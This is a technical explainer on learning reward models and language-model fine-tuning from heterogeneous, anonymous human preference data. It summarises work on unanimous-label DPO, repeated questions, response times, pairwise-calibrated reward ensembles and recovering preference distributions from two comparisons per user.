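With much richer data, an exact solution exists. Suppose that there are K equally common types of user, and that one user of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues look only at the pairs on which all K users agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a given user picks a over b are e raised to the power of that user's reward gap. Multiplying the odds for all K users adds up their gaps, so

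P(all pick a, given that they agree) = σ(K × g),

where g is again the average gap. Unanimous labels therefore behave like votes from one person whose reward gap is K times the average. Fitting DPO to these labels, with the reward gap multiplied by K, gives a *consistent* loss, meaning one that leads to the right language model as the amount of data grows.

In the summary example, the three types all pick medium over short 2.5% of the time and short over medium 6.9% of the time. Medium therefore wins only 27% of the unanimous results, even though it gets 50.3% of all votes. The fit correctly ranks short higher.

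But this method discards the other 90.6% of the results. When short is compared with long, the types agree less than 2% of the time. Agreement becomes rarer as the number of types grows, and ten indifferent users would agree on only about 0.2% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss of this kind must ignore all results with any disagreement. Their theorem covers losses that depend on the two responses only through the probabilities that the current and original language models give them. Many different combinations of preferences have the same average gap, and a loss that learned anything from results with disagreement would give the wrong answer for some of those combinations.

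The discarded labels contain useful information. A developer who knows each user's type can fit a separate reward function to each type's labels, including those on which the types disagree, and then average the functions. Shirali and colleagues suggest relabelling the pairs with this average and running ordinary DPO on the new labels. This uses all the data but requires training and storing a reward model for every type.

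They tested the unanimous loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. The labels came from three simulated user types, one preferring long responses, one short and one medium-length. They measured how often a model ranked two test responses in the same order as the average reward.

| | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair, from a random type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
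| Unanimous labels from all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

The comparison doesn't count discarded labels, because the researchers drew new labels from all three types for each pair until the types agreed. If the types agree 9.4% of the time, as for medium and short summaries, this takes 32 labels per pair on average, compared with one label in the first row. Real people with firm opinions might never agree, however often someone asked them.

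### Repeated questions and abstentions

Two labels from the same user can also help explain a single split vote. Saravanan and colleagues code a vote for a as +1 and a vote for b as −1. For each user, they consider the average label that the user would give if asked the same question many times. This average is 1 for someone who always picks a and 0 for a coin-flipper. They define three quantities:

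- μ, the mean of these averages across users, which anonymous votes determine
- τ, the variance of these averages across users, which they call *persistent disagreement*
- α, the probability that a random user has no preference when the question arrives.

If Y₁ and Y₂ are two labels from one user on the same question, then

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = τ.

Momentary slips are independent from one answer to the next, so only stable differences between users contribute to the covariance. This holds without assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

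The same fact gives a simple rule for rates of disagreement. Two labels coded as +1 and −1 differ with probability (1 − E[Y₁Y₂]) / 2. The expected product is μ² for two different users and μ² + τ for one user who answers twice. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other gives

(disagreement between different users) − (disagreement of a user with themselves) = τ/2.

For the coin-flippers, both rates are 50%, so τ is 0. For the two firm camps, different users disagree 50% of the time and nobody disagrees with themselves, so τ/2 is 0.5 and τ is 1.

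| | Votes for a | Different users disagree | Same user disagrees | τ | Users who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Real camps would probably fall in between. If users follow the Bradley–Terry model and the two camps have reward gaps of 2 and −2, each user disagrees with themselves 21% of the time, and τ is 0.58. τ is four times the variance of p_u, which Shirali and colleagues estimate and then convert into a variance of rewards.

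Repeated questions still can't separate the coin-flippers from the people with no preference, who click at random each time. An option to abstain does separate them, but it can't distinguish the coin-flippers from the two camps. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two additions together determine μ, τ and α, but neither does alone. With only anonymous votes, a 70–30 split is compatible with any τ from 0 to 0.84, or with up to 60% of users having no preference. These ranges assume that people without a preference choose each response equally often. If they tend to click the first response, even μ becomes unreliable.

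Precise estimates for a single question take a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to decide whether τ and α are above or below certain thresholds, and each is at least 0.1 away from its threshold. To guarantee the right decision with 95% confidence, the conservative bound that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires about 15,300 users who answer twice, 61,300 anonymous votes and 960 votes with an option to abstain. They also ran a simulation with larger differences, using 512 anonymous votes per question and at most 64 each of double answers and votes with an option to abstain. A rule using both of these additions could identify noise, camps and missing preferences, while a rule using only anonymous votes did little better than chance. The researchers tested their method only on data simulated from their own model.

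The main practical difficulty with asking users the same question twice is that they may remember their first answer. If half of the coin-flippers remember their first answer and repeat it, the rate at which users disagree with themselves falls from 50% to 25%, and the estimate of τ rises from 0 to 0.5. Users who only want to be consistent then appear to have firm opinions. If rewards are linear in known features, asking each user about two different pairs instead can be enough to recover the whole distribution. Rankings of three responses also provide linked judgments from one person.

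A high τ also doesn't show that people have different values. Two groups of annotators who interpreted the instructions differently would produce the same pattern.

### Response times instead of more labels

A developer who can ask each user only one question could also record how long the user takes to answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average reward can be learned from one choice per anonymous user if the data include response times and people decide in a particular way.

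They use the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard description of decision-making in psychology. While a user compares a with b, a running total of evidence starts at zero and moves at random, with a steady drift v equal to the user's reward gap. The user picks a when the total reaches a threshold L, or b when it reaches −L. A user with a higher threshold is more cautious, takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

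The model predicts that the user picks a with probability σ(2Lv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with reliability 2L. The average decision time is L tanh(Lv) / v, or L² when v is 0. If L is ½, the predictions are as follows, with time in arbitrary units:

| Reward gap | Chance of picking a | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.12 |
| 40 | 100.0% | 0.0125 |

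Users choose almost identically with a gap of 4 and a gap of 40, but their average decision time is 90% shorter with a gap of 40. Response times therefore reveal differences in strength of preference that choices barely show, because σ is nearly flat at large gaps. They would also separate the coin-flippers, whose gap is 0, from the two camps, because the coin-flippers take longer to decide.

To estimate the average reward gap, Echenique and colleagues multiply each vote, coded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time, then average the results. For a very quick answer at time t, the weight is approximately L/t − 1/L. If L is ½, a vote at time 0.05 has a weight of 8, while one at time 0.25 has a weight of only about 0.3. They prove that the expected value of this average equals the average reward gap, whatever the distribution of gaps across users. For responses described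 by known features, they combine the weighted votes with linear regression to estimate the average user's reward function.

The weights require a value for L, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from how rare the fastest answers are. They assume that L is the same for all users, just as the Bradley–Terry model is conventionally given one reliability parameter for everyone, so response times can't be used to tell whether one person cares more than another or is just more careful. If users' thresholds vary, the estimate of L approaches the threshold of the least cautious users, so the weights are wrong for everyone else.

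In simulations that followed the model, the error of the new estimator kept falling as the number of votes grew, while the error of Bradley–Terry fitting levelled off. The researchers also used data from an experiment in which 98 people made 13,793 choices, about 140 each, between a smaller amount of money on the same day and a larger amount up to a year later. They fitted a reward function with two features to each person's choices and averaged the results to get a target. They then tried to recover this target from random samples of choices without using people's identities.

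With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the target was about 0.998 with response times (an angle of roughly 4°) and between 0.993 and 0.994 without them (roughly 6.5°). Response times improved the estimate only slightly because Bradley–Terry fitting already came close, and a two-feature reward function is far simpler than one for chatbot responses.

Reading time is likely to be a bigger problem when people compare chatbot responses than when they compare sums of money. Someone comparing two long answers may spend most of the time reading, and that time doesn't reflect the strength of their preference. Echenique and colleagues can correct for reading time when it adds the same fixed delay to every answer, but not when the delay varies unpredictably between people. They suggest handling differences in length by adding a feature to the reward function. None of this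 has been tested on language model responses, because the standard preference datasets don't include response times.

Even if response times accurately measured how strongly each user feels about one pair, one comparison per user would not reveal whether the people who strongly prefer long summaries are also the ones who want blunt advice.

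## Pairwise calibration: several reward functions that match the vote shares

Many different populations can produce the same anonymous votes, so a developer might settle for any set of reward functions that reproduces those votes. Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira look for a small set of this kind in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), without trying to recover the true distribution over reward functions. The reward functions in the set disagree with one another about as often as people do, and a developer can train a separate language model on each.

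### Matching every vote share

The researchers call such a set an *ensemble*. It contains k reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1. Given two responses a and b to prompt x, each function casts its whole weight for the response it scores higher. The ensemble's vote share for a is therefore

q(x, a, b) = Σ_j α_j 1[r_j(x, a) > r_j(x, b)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Let p(x, a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a. The ensemble is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if

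E[(q(x, a, b) − p(x, a, b))²] ≤ ε.

The average is over prompts and over pairs of responses written by the original language model. An ε of 0.01 means a typical error of 10 percentage points.

Micha's lecture slides, *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, give a small example in which three annotators all rank response C last, but two prefer A to B and one prefers B to A. A single reward function has to assign the whole vote share to either A or B, so it misses the true share by at least a third. Two functions weighted 2/3 and 1/3 match the vote shares on every pair.

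The definition assumes that votes contain no noise, so that every annotator has a definite preference about every pair and some reward function reproduces all of their choices. If the votes came from the coin-flippers in the previous section, a calibrated ensemble would contain opposing reward functions, and the developer would train opposing chatbots for people who all have the same tastes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites behavioural research showing that people often answer questions they have no real opinion about, and argues that developers should check for stable preferences before personalising anything. Zhang and colleagues, however, attribute most of the disagreement in their datasets to individual taste, not to labelling errors.

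Firm votes are also only an approximation to what the trained language models would do. Suppose that a developer tunes a model on reward function r, with κ again controlling how far it may move from the original model. When the tuned model produces either a or b, the chance that it produces a is

σ((r(a) − r(b))/κ + log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))).

This approaches a firm vote only as κ approaches 0. For example, when κ and the reward gap are both 1 and the original model finds both responses equally likely, the chance of choosing the higher-reward response is 73%. The researchers use firm votes anyway, because a definition based on the tuned models would be harder to analyse.

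### Size, outliers and new data

A perfect ensemble always exists, since it could include every annotator's reward function. For one prompt with m responses, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are enough, or 46 for ten responses. But finding one is provably NP-hard, even for one prompt and with exact vote shares, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Finding a perfect ensemble is hard because, with many responses, it is difficult to tell whether any ensemble could match the vote shares. For example, if 70% of people preferred A to B, 70% preferred B to C and 70% preferred C to A, no ensemble could match those shares, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. The proof shows that a fast way of finding perfect ensembles would also solve the NP-hard problem of ordering a set of items so that the order violates as few given pairwise preferences as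 possible.

Approximate calibration needs surprisingly few functions. For any ε, some ensemble of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, is ε-pairwise calibrated. The proof imagines drawing k annotators at random and giving their reward functions equal weights:

1. If the true vote share on a pair is p, the share among the k sampled annotators has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k).
2. The expected squared error, averaged over all pairs, is therefore at most 1/(4k).
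3. At least one possible draw must do as well as the average draw.

So 25 functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points, and 100 for 5 points, however large the population is. The proof doesn't show how to find them, because nobody has the annotators' reward functions to sample from.

An ensemble could match the vote shares and still include a function that favours things most people reject. The researchers measure this with a *disagreement score*, the chance that a function and a random annotator disagree about a random pair. Let D be the lowest score that any reward function can achieve. For any c of at least 2, they call a function an outlier if its score is above cD + (c + 1)√ε. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(c − 1) of the weight in an ε-pairwise calibrated ensemble. A developer can get rid of them by deleting that much weight, starting with the functions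 that differ most from the ensemble's own vote shares. The squared error is then at most

(√ε + 1/(c − 1))².

For example, let D be 0.05, ε be 0.0025 and c be 6. Then functions that disagree with a random annotator more than 65% of the time hold at most 20% of the weight, and deleting them raises the typical error from 5 percentage points to at most 25.

This guarantee is useful only when people mostly agree. On MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators side with the majority, so D is at least 0.37. A score can't exceed 1, so nothing counts as an outlier once c reaches about 2.7. For smaller c, the theorem allows outliers to hold more than half of the weight. The disagreement score also doesn't separate harmful viewpoints from unpopular ones, so removing outliers may remove a minority's viewpoint.

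The last theorem concerns new prompts and new annotators from the same population. It limits how far the average error on N training pairs can differ from its expected value on new data collected in the same way. Apart from a small term for the confidence level, the limit is

√(2h ln(eN/h)/N), where h = 20(v + 1)k ln(2(v + 1)k).

Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of choices the reward functions can produce. For weighted sums of 4,096 features, it is at most 4,096. With eight such functions, h is about 7.3 million, and the limit stays above 1, the largest possible error, until there are about 39 million pairs. Bounds of this kind are usually very loose. This one is more useful for its implication that the data requirement grows roughly in proportion to k, which favours small ensembles.

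### Several annotators per pair

To estimate vote shares directly, a developer needs several annotators per pair. It doesn't matter whether any annotator labels more than one pair. Let f be the share of n annotators who chose a. For a given pair, the expected squared error against the observed share is

E[(q − f)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

With five annotators and a true share of 60%, sampling alone adds 0.24/5 = 0.048 to the expected squared error when an ensemble is compared with the observed vote share. An ensemble that matched the true share exactly would therefore appear to miss it by about 22 percentage points, the square root of 0.048.

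The extra term is the same for every ensemble, so with enough data the ensemble with the lowest measured error is still the best one. But the term inflates the reported errors, especially on datasets with fewer annotators per pair. A developer can correct for this by subtracting an unbiased estimate of the term, f(1 − f)/(n − 1), from each pair's measured error.

In principle, one annotator per pair is enough, given enough pairs, because a single random label equals the true share on average. Majority labels are a more serious problem. If five annotators vote and the dataset records only the winner, a response with 60% support wins 68% of the time, and adding more pairs doesn't correct the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels predict a clear winner even when annotators are divided. Halpern and colleagues add in their 2026 survey that majority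 labels change the voting rule behind Bradley–Terry fitting from Borda count to the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each response beats by majority.

Developers often publish only combined labels. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), HelpSteer2 originally included only the mean of its annotators' scores, and a later update added the individual scores.

A developer who can pay for 20,000 labels could collect five on each of 4,000 pairs, which would give a rough vote share for every pair, or one on each of 20,000 pairs, which would cover more prompts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites Dorner and Hardt as showing that large budgets can favour more items over repeated labels, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons. The better choice also depends on the purpose. In model evaluation, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation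 through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that measures sensitive to the whole distribution of responses gave statistically significant results on two datasets with only 1,000 responses in total, but needed 40 to 100 responses per item.

Asking 200 people to label 100 pairs each would also produce 20,000 labels, and would show how each person's answers on different pairs are related. Pairwise calibration doesn't use that information. It needs pairs that several people judged, so the researchers couldn't train on PRISM, a dataset in which people rate responses in their own conversations. PRISM has many labels per person but no such shared pairs.

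### Training one reward model at a time

Fitting all the reward models and their weights together would take too much computation, so the researchers add one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the observed vote shares, using the squared error (f − σ(r₁(a) − r₁(b)))².
2. Let the current ensemble vote on every training pair, and calculate the remaining error e = f − q.
3. Train a new reward model r_j by minimizing (e − σ(r_j(a) − r_j(b)))².
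4. Add the new model and refit all the weights to minimize the ensemble's squared error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the ensemble reaches a chosen size or stops improving on validation data.

The loss in step 3 depends on which response comes first in the pair. Averaged over both orders, it pulls σ(r_j(a) − r_j(b)) towards ½ + e. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a and the ensemble has one model, which votes for a. Then e is −0.4, and the loss pulls this value for the new model towards 0.1, a clear preference for b. If this were the only pair, step 4 would give the two models weights of 0.6 and 0.4, matching the votes exactly.

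If instead all the annotators prefer a and the existing model votes for a, then e is 0 and the loss pulls the new model towards ½, so it doesn't train the new model to favor either response. Later models learn to correct the ensemble's mistakes, and nothing in the loss makes their choices resemble those of any one person.

### Experiments on four datasets

The researchers trained ensembles of up to eight reward models, all based on Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets.

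| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Labels per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | Ten reward models | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |

Reddit TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. Most of its pairs have only one label, so the researchers kept only the small fraction of pairs with at least two.

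A single reward function that has to cast firm votes achieves its lowest error by always siding with the majority. Its squared error is then (1 − M)², where M is the majority's share. On held-out prompts from all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than this, and the improvement levelled off at about six models.

This baseline is demanding in one respect, because the imaginary function knows what the majority prefers on every held-out pair. But it is easy to beat when people disagree a lot. Predicting a 50–50 split on every pair gives a squared error of (M − ½)², and

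(1 − M)² − (M − ½)² = ¾ − M.

So always predicting 50% beats the best single function whenever the average majority share is below 75%. Using the averages in the table, the margin is 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2. Two opposite reward functions with equal weights also predict 50% every time, and they contain no information about what people want. The improvements on Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM are therefore better evidence that the ensembles learned something, although of those two, only Reddit TL;DR has labels from people.

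An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would have been a tougher comparison, because it can predict 60% for a pair without an ensemble. The researchers didn't report that comparison. However, such a model would still lead to only one chatbot, and they wanted several.

The researchers tested whether the reward models differed by generating 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts and having every model rank them. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ between two models in the same ensemble was 0.15 for MultiPref, 0.20 for HelpSteer2, 0.26 for PersonalLLM and 0.40 for Reddit TL;DR. In the MultiPref ensemble, individual values ranged from −0.33 to 0.69.

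The models weren't copies of one another, but a low τ can come from poor training as well as from distinct viewpoints. As an illustration, the researchers hand-picked a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts. The first five models trained on one dataset all chose cautious, neutral answers that differed mainly in length and emphasis. The researchers didn't train chatbots on the reward models or check whether any model's choices matched a real annotator's.

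### Two questions with even splits

Suppose that users differ over whether summaries should be long or short and whether advice should be blunt or gentle, and that each question splits them 50–50. At least three populations fit:

| | Long, blunt | Long, gentle | Short, blunt | Short, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Population 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Population 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

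An ensemble with one long-and-blunt function and one short-and-gentle function, equally weighted, is perfectly calibrated for all three. It describes everybody in population 1 but nobody in population 2, where a user who picks the chatbot that writes long summaries also gets blunt advice they don't want. Responses that combine length and tone don't help tell the populations apart, because every user in each population has an equally common opposite, so any comparison can split evenly.

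If 20% of users want short summaries and 20% want gentle advice, these could be the same people or two separate groups. Two functions with weights of 80% and 20% match the votes in either case, but describing two separate groups takes three functions. Preferring small ensembles therefore favours putting both minority views into one function, even if no one holds both.

Calibration on pairs also doesn't determine what people would choose from a longer list. In the earlier summary-length example, two functions, one that always scores longer summaries higher and one that always scores shorter ones higher, together come within 0.3 percentage points of all three vote shares. Neither ranks medium first, although a third of users do. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest collecting rankings or asking people to pick the best of several responses. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues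 cites a proof that best-of-three choices can identify essentially the whole distribution under suitable assumptions.

Another approach is to train on anonymous labels and then ask each new user to compare a few pairs, as Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) do in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. They describe every option by a list of features and subtract the loser's features from the winner's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and the new user's answers determine how much weight each direction and its opposite receive. If length and bluntness are separate directions, someone who wants long summaries and gentle advice can get both.

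Reversing an anonymous label flips the sign of a difference, which changes the directions only by changing the average difference. The directions therefore mostly reflect how the options vary, and most of the information about preferences comes from the new user's answers. Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving and robot-control tasks, not on chatbots.

### Why accept reward functions that match nobody?

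The researchers mainly argue that matching the votes is the most a developer can do with anonymous data. They also argue against sorting annotators into groups, whether by demographics or by similar answers. Grouping assumes that each group's preferences stay the same across contexts, but preferences shift with context, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Small groups may also provide too little data to train on.

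This argument also creates a problem for ensembles. Each reward function in an ensemble keeps a single viewpoint across all prompts, and so would a chatbot trained on it. If people's preferences are as changeable as the researchers suggest, a user who agrees with one of these chatbots about summaries has little reason to expect to agree with it about anything else. The researchers therefore suggest choosing a chatbot separately for each prompt, based on a preference the user has stated.

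They also argue for a small ensemble on social grounds. A chatbot that fits each user perfectly could reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarization, while a few viewpoints would preserve some variety without telling everyone what they want to hear. A developer could accept this argument about how chatbots should behave and still want the few viewpoints offered to be ones that people actually hold.

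How much the mismatch matters depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. A system could show users answers from every chatbot, or combine them into a consensus statement, without knowing which views the same person holds. It could also pick a chatbot at random according to the weights, which keeps answers varied but doesn't give people what they prefer. In the summary-length example, choosing at random between long and short summaries gives an average reward no higher than giving everyone a long one. On highly contested subjects, the researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

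## Two comparisons per user: recovering the distribution under linear utilities

Anonymous votes can show that half of users want long summaries and half want blunt advice, but not whether these are the same people. Asking each user both questions would settle this. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that, under demanding assumptions, two comparisons per user are enough to determine the entire distribution over reward functions, and one is enough to rank responses by average reward. The second result is consistent with the impossibility theorem for anonymous data because that theorem's proof relies on users whom these assumptions exclude. The researchers didn't test either result on real or simulated users.

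### Users as directions

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a piece of text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Write x(a) for the embedding of response a together with its prompt, and m for how many numbers it contains. Each user has a list of m weights, θ, and the reward of a response is the weighted sum

r_θ(a) = θ · x(a) = θ₁x₁(a) + … + θ_m x_m(a).

The squares of a user's weights add up to 1, so each user can be represented as a point on a sphere of radius 1, or equivalently as a direction.

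When a user compares a with b, only the difference q = x(a) − x(b) matters. The user picks a if θ · q is positive, which means that the angle between θ and q is less than 90°. The plane through the centre of the sphere at right angles to q divides the sphere in half, and the answer shows which half contains θ. In the basic model, users never make mistakes, and the researcher can find a pair of responses for any direction q.

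For example, suppose m is 2 and the features are length and bluntness. A user who cares only about long responses is (1, 0), one who cares only about bluntness is (0, 1), and one who wants both equally is (0.71, 0.71).

### Finding the average user from one comparison each

Imagine asking one user about many random directions. Record q whenever the user picks a, record zero whenever the user picks b, and average the results. In two dimensions, the recorded directions fill the half-circle centred on θ. Their sideways parts cancel, so the average points along θ, and its length is

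(1/2π) ∫ cos t dt = 1/π, with t running from −π/2 to π/2.

The same symmetry works in any dimension. Writing y for the answer (1 for a, 0 for b), the average of y × q over random directions is c_m × θ, where

c_m = Γ(m/2) / (2√π Γ((m + 1)/2)).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The constant is 1/π when m is 2 and close to 1/√(2πm) when m is large.

Averaging works the same way whether one user answers many questions or many users answer one each. Averaging y × q over users and directions, then dividing by c_m, gives the average user's weights. The average reward of any response is then the dot product of these weights and the response's embedding.

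For example, let 60% of users be (1, 0) and 40% be (0, 1).

| Response a, compared with b | Length camp | Bluntness camp | Votes for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and blunter | a | a | 100% |
| Shorter and blunter | b | a | 40% |
| Shorter and gentler | b | b | 0% |
| Longer and gentler | a | b | 60% |

Each row covers a quarter of the circle. Integrating q over a quarter and dividing by 2π gives (±1, ±1)/(2π), with signs that depend on the quarter. Weighting by votes gives

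[(1, 1) + 0.4 × (−1, 1) + 0.6 × (1, −1)] / (2π) = (0.6, 0.4)/π.

Multiplying by π gives (0.6, 0.4), which is indeed the average of the users.

Take a pair with q = (0.5, −0.87), so that a is somewhat longer but much gentler. It wins 60% of the votes, yet its average reward is lower by about 0.05, because the bluntness camp loses more than the length camp gains. The votes on this pair alone can't show that, but the calculation gets it right because votes on pairs in other directions reveal what each camp cares about. The model then determines how much each camp gains or loses on this pair.

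### What one comparison misses

The average user is the *first moment* of the distribution. The second moment consists of the averages of all products of two weights, such as θ₁² and θ₁θ₂, and the kth moment consists of the averages of all products of k weights. The first two moments are enough to calculate how much the reward of a response varies across users.

One comparison per user can't determine the second moment. Suppose half of the users have parameter θ and the other half have −θ. Their votes split 50–50 on every question, whatever θ is. A population that disagrees only about length therefore produces the same votes as one that disagrees only about bluntness, even though the users in each care about different things.

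*Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) describes exactly what information is missing in an economic model with the same structure. Let f(θ) be the density of users in direction θ. One answer per user can reveal the difference f(θ) − f(−θ) for every direction, but never the sum f(θ) + f(−θ). (Half the difference is the odd part of f, and half the sum is the even part.) Two users with opposite weights always split their votes between the two responses, so adding such pairs to a population only pulls the votes towards 50%, and the pull is the same whichever axis the pairs lie along.

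One comparison per user determines the whole distribution if all users lie in one half of the sphere. At least one of f(θ) and f(−θ) is then zero, so their difference is enough to find both. Economists can often assume that users lie in one half because nobody prefers to pay more for the same product. A developer might similarly assume that everybody prefers accurate answers to inaccurate ones, other things being equal. Gautier and Kitamura note that the assumption is testable, since it restricts the differences that one comparison per user reveals.

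### Why a second comparison is enough

Suppose instead that each user answers two questions, with directions q₁ and q₂ chosen independently at random. For a user with weights θ, the vectors y₁q₁ and y₂q₂ both have mean c_m θ. The product of entry i of the first and entry j of the second therefore has mean c_m² θᵢθⱼ. Averaging these products over users and dividing by c_m² gives the second moment of θ. Similarly, k comparisons per user give the kth moment.

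This distinguishes the three populations that produced identical votes in the earlier example of length and tone. The average of θ₁θ₂ is ½ if everyone who wants long responses also wants blunt ones, −½ if they all want gentle ones, and 0 if the two preferences are unrelated.

Even the second moment doesn't determine the distribution. Four equal groups at the corners (long and blunt, long and gentle, and so on) have the same first three moments as users spread evenly around the circle. Ge and colleagues prove that for any k, two distributions can share their first k moments and differ in the next. All the moments together determine the distribution, but we can't ask every user an unlimited number of questions. Surprisingly, Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons per user are enough to recover the distribution.

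In two dimensions, the idea needs only some trigonometry. Let t be a user's angle and s the angle of a question. Knowing every moment is equivalent to knowing the population averages of cos t, cos 2t, cos 3t and so on, along with the corresponding sines. For one user, the average of y × cos(js) over random questions is

[sin(jπ/2) / (jπ)] × cos(jt).

The constant in brackets is 1/π for j = 1, zero for j = 2 and −1/(3π) for j = 3. It is zero for every even j because the user picks a on exactly half of the circle, where an even wave completes a whole number of cycles and averages to zero. One answer per user therefore reveals only the odd waves.

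But products of odd waves contain even waves:

- cos 2t = 2 cos t × cos t − 1
- cos 4t = 2 cos t × cos 3t − cos 2t.

Each user's first answer gives an estimate of cos t, and their second gives an estimate of cos 3t. Because the questions are independent, the product of the two estimates is correct on average, so averaging it over users estimates the average of cos t × cos 3t. Every even wave can be built up in this way. The proof for higher dimensions replaces these waves with spherical harmonics, their equivalents on a sphere.

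The result concerns the distribution across the population. Two answers from one person only narrow that person's direction down to a wedge, so personalising a chatbot takes more answers from each user.

### One graded answer

One question per user can be enough if it asks whether the user *strongly* prefers a to b, meaning that the reward gap is at least some threshold τ between 0 and 1. Ge and colleagues prove that the answers determine the whole distribution for almost every τ.

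The two pairs of opposite camps show why this helps. Suppose users are asked, with τ = 0.5, whether they strongly prefer a response that is longer by 1 and equally blunt. Half say yes if the camps disagree about length, but none do if the camps disagree about bluntness.

A graded yes covers less than half of the circle, so the even waves no longer cancel, but other waves may. In two dimensions, a threshold of τ = 0.5 gives an arc of 120°, which is exactly one cycle of cos 3t, so that wave cancels. Any τ is enough to recover the first two moments. For finer detail, though, every threshold has others arbitrarily close to it at which some wave cancels. Ge and colleagues give no bound on how many users the method needs.

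It also requires everyone to mean the same thing by "strongly" and the researcher to know the length of q as well as its direction. A "no" is also ambiguous, since it could come from someone who slightly prefers a or someone who detests it.

### How many users

With an allowed error of ε, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of users that Ge and colleagues prove sufficient grow as follows:

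| Quantity | Comparisons per user | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1 | m/ε² |
| Second moment | 2 | m/ε² |
| Fourth moment | 4 | m²/ε² |
| Fourth moment | 2 | (m + 1)¹⁴/ε² |

In general, estimating the kth moment takes about m^(k/2)/ε² users with k comparisons each, rounding k/2 up, and (m + 1)^(3k+2)/ε² users with two each. For the fourth moment with ten features, m² is 100 and (m + 1)¹⁴ is about 380 trillion. These are upper limits, and a better method might need far fewer users. Fine detail still takes more data to recover, because estimating cos(jt) means multiplying every answer by jπ, which also multiplies the random error. Gautier and Kitamura point out that tiny errors in vote shares can become large errors in the estimated distribution, so their method smooths away the finest waves.

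By a direct calculation, the typical error in estimating the average user's weights is about √(πm/n) with n users and m features. An error of 0.1 therefore takes about 3,000 users with ten features and about 1.3 million with 4,096, the number in LLaMA 7B. That error is small compared with one user's weights, which have length 1, but it may not be small compared with the average weights, because the weights of users who disagree partly cancel out.

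### What the moments are for

The first moment is enough to choose the response with the highest average reward. If no embedding has norm greater than B and the estimate of the first moment is off by ε, the chosen response's average reward is at most 2εB below the best.

Two moments are enough to penalize inequality. Ge and colleagues score a response by its average reward minus α times the standard deviation across users, where α sets how much inequality counts. In the earlier population of a 60% length camp and a 40% bluntness camp, a response with embedding (1, 0) gives the length camp a reward of 1 and the bluntness camp 0, so its average is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.49. A response at (0.5, 0.5) gives everyone 0.5 and scores higher when α exceeds about 0.2. Halving the guaranteed error for this score takes about 16 times as many users, compared with 4 times for average reward.

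Another problem with the penalty is that it depends on where the embedding places its zero. Adding (0, 1) to both embeddings changes no comparison, because their difference stays the same. But everyone's reward for the first response becomes 1, while the reward for the second becomes 0.5 for the length camp and 1.5 for the bluntness camp. With α at 1, this reverses the ranking. This is the familiar problem that preference pairs don't fix each user's zero point. The linear model settles it by assuming that every user gives an all-zero embedding a reward of zero, but such an embedding has no particular meaning in a language model.

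The same problem affects *Nash welfare*, the average logarithm of users' rewards, which favours responses that give no user a very low reward. Nash welfare is defined only when every reward is positive. If the highest possible reward is nine times the lowest, the first four moments determine Nash welfare to within 0.025.

Choosing a representative set of responses avoids the problem. Each user's reward is that of their favourite response in the set, and shifting the embeddings changes the rewards of all a user's options by the same amount. Suppose a developer offers one long, blunt response at (1, 1) and one short, gentle response at (−1, −1). Everyone gets a reward of 1.41 if users want either long and blunt or short and gentle responses, but 0 if they want either long and gentle or short and blunt ones. The second moment distinguishes these populations, so the developer would know which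 pair to offer.

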